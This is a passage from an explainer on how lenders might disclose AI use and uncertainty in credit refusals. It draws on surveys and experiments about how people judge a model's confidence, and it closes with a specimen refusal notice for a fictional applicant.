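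Yonder also asked what people could do if investment advice from a general-purpose AI tool went wrong. Only 40% knew they would have no formal route to complain. Among people who used AI for their personal finances, 41% chose a route that doesn't exist. A lender therefore shouldn't assume that a refused applicant knows how to challenge its decision.

### Whether mentioning AI lowers trust

A lender may fear that customers will trust it less if it tells them it uses a model. In the US survey, 92% of people agreed at least somewhat that they want companies to tell them when AI is involved, but only 20% would be comfortable with AI that approves or denies mortgages. These answers suggest that disclosure could reduce trust in a lender, but they don't measure the effect. To measure it, researchers would have to give people the same decision with and without a mention of AI and compare their reactions.

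People may react more mildly to a real automated credit decision than to an imagined mortgage refusal, since 37% of those who reported such a decision felt positive about it. But many in that group presumably got the credit they wanted.

Customers are sometimes right to trust a model less. If the model often misreads the accounts of self-employed people, the electrician has good reason to doubt its score. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) cites an experiment by Metzger and co-authors in which plain-language disclaimers about a model's limitations reduced people's excessive trust in it. A lender should aim to increase customers' doubt about wrong decisions more than their doubt about right ones.

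### How people judge a model's confidence

People find it hard to tell right answers from wrong ones by reading a model's explanation. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed 301 people answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a small version of GPT-4o, which are all old models now. Participants judged how likely each answer was to be right. They saw the model's explanation but not the probability the model had internally assigned to its answer.

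The researchers measured two gaps. The calibration gap is the difference between how well people's confidence matches the model's accuracy and how well the model's internal confidence matches it. On the multiple-choice questions, people generally overestimated the models' accuracy. The discrimination gap concerns the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. The researchers measured this ability with the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer receives a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect judgement.

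The models' internal confidence distinguished correct from incorrect answers with an AUC of 0.75 to 0.78, while people who read the explanations scored only 0.59 to 0.60. The explanations therefore did not convey most of the models' information about which answers were likely to be wrong.

In a second experiment, the researchers varied the length of the models' explanations and whether they were worded as "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure". People's confidence in the answers rose and fell with the wording. They also trusted longer explanations more, although the extra length didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Their AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with only the answer and the model's stated confidence.

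When Steyvers and colleagues then kept only the responses whose wording matched the model's internal confidence, both gaps narrowed. This was a new analysis of existing responses, so it is weaker evidence than a new experiment. The participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions didn't improve, because recognising a doubtful answer didn't give them the knowledge to find a better one.

Similar phrases can have quite different effects. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how often people relied on answers that began with each of several dozen expressions of certainty.

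| Wording | How often people relied on the answer |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
| "I'm pretty confident it's" | 84% |
| "I'm sure it's" | 88% |
| "I know it's" | 100% |

The percentages are all multiples of four, which suggests about 25 responses per phrase, so small differences probably mean little. But people could easily trust a model more than they should if it began every answer with "I'm pretty confident".

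How a model phrases its doubt also matters. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, had 404 people answer medical questions, some of them with help from a fictional AI search engine. When the AI expressed doubt in the first person, people agreed with it less often and gave more accurate answers, apparently because they followed fewer of its mistakes, though they still followed some. Impersonal expressions of doubt had weaker effects that were not statistically significant, but that doesn't prove they have no effect.

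### When more detail makes people check less

One way to strengthen a vague warning is to show exactly where a model's answer is uncertain. Villavicencio and colleagues tested this with 192 people, who each answered eight difficult medical questions with help from a language model that was right on four and wrong on four. One group saw no information about uncertainty. The other groups saw a single uncertainty score for the whole answer, a diagram with a score for each step of the argument, or shading on individual words with high uncertainty.

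The shaded words made people agree with the model more often. The single score and the diagram lowered people's confidence in their own answers, and those who saw the diagram also searched the web and opened the provided links less often. None of the displays reliably improved accuracy, perhaps because the questions were too hard for laypeople.

The displays differed in design and in how the researchers calculated uncertainty, so the level of detail may not explain all the differences. The scores could also be overconfident when the answer was wrong. The researchers left them that way to reflect how current methods perform, so their results don't show how people would respond to reliable scores.

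Other experiments have had similar results. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) cites evidence that explanations can increase people's reliance on AI without improving their decisions, and that citations can raise trust even when they support an answer only weakly. Access to the sources may help people identify wrong answers. In the electrician's loan refusal, the nearest equivalent to a source is the bank transaction that the model treated as a debt, which she can check in a way that she can't check a paragraph about her "overall financial profile".

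### The decline of medical disclaimers

A disclosure may also disappear when a provider updates its models. *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (2025) tested models released between 2022 and 2025 on health questions and on 1,500 medical images, including mammograms and chest X-rays. The researchers counted answers with a disclaimer that the model wasn't qualified to give medical advice. For health questions, the share of answers with one fell from about 26% in 2022 to about 1% in 2025.

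The researchers warned that without disclaimers people might overestimate how reliable the answers are, according to Morton's *AI chatbots aren't giving patients safety warnings for imaging exams*, which covers the study's publication in *npj Digital Medicine* that October. The study didn't measure how readers responded. Its count of disclaimers also excludes some useful advice, because simply telling someone to see a doctor did not count as a disclaimer, as EMARKETER's *Chatbots scale back their medical advice warnings* notes.

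Chat services commonly display a fixed warning that the model can make mistakes. Villavicencio and colleagues observe that people often accept wrong answers despite these warnings. Because the warning is the same for every answer, it can make people more cautious in general but can't help them tell which answers are wrong.

A lender that lets its model write refusal letters could lose a caveat in the same way after an update. It should put any essential statement in the fixed part of the letter, where a change of model can't remove it.

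### People who use a model and people it judges

Nearly all these experiments studied people who see a model's answer and can accept it, check it or ignore it. The loan officer is in the same position, so the findings apply fairly directly to what she sees on her screen. The electrician can't ignore the score, because the lender has already acted on it. She can only accept the refusal or challenge it.

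Wording that works for an officer might fail for an applicant. An officer who learns that the model is unsure may read the file more carefully. An applicant who learns this may appeal, or may conclude that the process is arbitrary and an appeal would be pointless. These experiments can't show which reaction is more likely.

The electrician also has an advantage over the study participants, who often didn't know enough to correct a doubtful answer. If the lender tells her about the supposed debt, she can recognise it as a transfer between her own accounts.

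Surveys provide little evidence about people in her position. Only 16% of respondents to the US survey knew that an automated system had made a credit decision about them, and the published results don't separate those who were approved from those who were refused.

### Whether disclosure helps or shifts the burden

Consumer Reports argues that people need this information to defend themselves. In *Erroneous and Unfair AI Decision Systems*, it calls for laws requiring firms to give people information they can act on before and after a decision, and to let them correct and appeal the decision. Its *Consumer Welfare in the Age of Generative AI* adds that the reasons in refusal notices often don't show people what they could do differently.

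The best evidence for this view comes from people who could check a firm's statement against other information, as Jake Moffatt and Cursor's users did.

Sceptics reply that disclosure can overload people, and some experimental evidence supports them. In a study by He and co-authors, cited by Villavicencio and colleagues, people who saw each step of a model's work became more critical of it but had more information than they could handle, and their joint performance with the model did not improve. The survey finding that 63% want every factor and its weight doesn't refute this objection, because people may ask for more than they can use. Still, the experiments give more reason for shortening notices than for omitting them.

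Disclosure can also make customers responsible for finding the lender's mistakes. Suppose 6% of the lender's 872 refusals in a quarter, about 52, are wrong. If one in ten of the people wrongly refused appeals and every appeal succeeds, the lender corrects about five refusals and leaves 47 in place. Consumer Reports favours disclosure but makes a related criticism of opt-out rules, saying they burden people with complicated procedures for using rights they may not know they have. In its survey, 46% of people named financial companies among those most responsible for making sure AI is used fairly, while 15% named individual consumers.

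The most serious objection to disclosure is that it could excuse the use of a bad system. A lender that has announced a 20% error rate may feel less pressure to reduce it. Green made the same objection to relying on human oversight. The experiments on wording don't test whether disclosure has this effect, and it could instead embarrass a lender into improving the system. New York's lawmakers hoped published audits would do that, but some employers with poor results didn't publish them.

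Part of the disagreement comes from treating all disclosures alike. The facts the lender relied on can help an applicant correct an error, while a general warning mostly protects the lender. An error rate is more useful to auditors and supervisors than to applicants, but it can help an applicant judge whether an appeal is worth her time. None of these disclosures makes an unsuitable model fit to use, so the lender should set a maximum acceptable error rate before using the model on customers.

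### A specimen notice for the electrician

The notice below is this reference's own illustration, with fictional figures. It omits the standard legal text that a US lender must add.

> **We have not approved your application for a $4,000 loan**
>
> An AI language model read your application and scored it 57 out of 100. We lend at 60 or above. A loan officer saw the score and confirmed the refusal.
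>
> These facts lowered your score:
>
> - Your oldest credit account is 14 months old.
> - You appear to owe $310 a month to an account ending in 4417.
>
> We tested each one by changing it in a copy of your application and scoring the copy several times. If either fact is wrong, please tell us.
>
> We are most likely to be wrong about applications that score just below 60. Our staff took 80 refused applications that had scored 55 to 59 and decided them again without seeing the scores. They would have approved 16 (20%). Because we checked only 80, the true figure could be from 13% to 30%.
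>
> We do not know everything that affected your score, because neither we nor the company that makes the model can fully trace how it reached its answer. The model can also give the same application different scores. When we ran yours 20 more times, it reached 60 in six.
>
> You can ask for a person to decide again from the beginning, without seeing the score or our first decision, by replying YES or calling 555-0142 by January 31. This is free, and you do not have to give a reason. We will answer within ten working days.

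The opening describes the model's role because most people want to know when a financial company uses AI. It also describes what the officer did. If she only confirmed the score, the lender shouldn't claim that she assessed the application herself.

The notice gives specific facts so that the electrician can check them against her records. The lender tested both facts because a model's written reasons may omit what changed its answer. The notice doesn't include the complete list of weighted factors that 63% of Americans would want, because nobody can yet produce a reliable list for a language model.

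The error rate covers only applications close to the threshold because an overall rate could mislead. Suppose staff decided 400 refused applications again and would have approved 24, or 6%. If 16 of those 24 were among the 80 applications that had scored 55 to 59, staff would have approved 20% of that group, and the overall 6% would greatly understate the chance that the lender was wrong about an applicant who scored 57. The range from 13% to 30% is the 95% confidence interval for the 20%. Staff worked without the scores to avoid automation bias, but they can also be wrong, so the 20% measures how often they disagreed with the system.

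The lender writes "We do not know" because first-person doubt had the clearest effect in the experiment by Kim and colleagues. They tested statements a model made to its users, so the wording may work differently in a letter from a lender. The electrician can see from the repeat runs that chance affected the result, which gives her a concrete example of the uncertainty.

The last paragraph offers a new decision because a reviewer who saw the first one might repeat it. In the US survey, 48% of people wanted a person to review the decision if an AI error affected them, and 50% said a simple way to dispute or appeal AI decisions would increase their trust. An applicant who suspects a mistake only has to reply with one word, and doesn't have to prove the mistake before someone will look.

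The notice is still longer than many refusal letters, and people may trust it more because of its length. Kim and colleagues recommend testing language models with users before deploying them widely, and the same advice applies to this notice. A lender could give volunteers fictional bank records and a refusal letter, in either its usual form or the new one, and plant an error in half of the letters. If 30% of people who received a wrong refusal in the usual form challenged it, the test would need about 350 people with wrong refusals for each form to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 40% with the new form.

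The lender should also count how many people challenge correct refusals. If challenges to correct and incorrect refusals rise equally, the new notice has made people more suspicious without helping them recognise mistakes.
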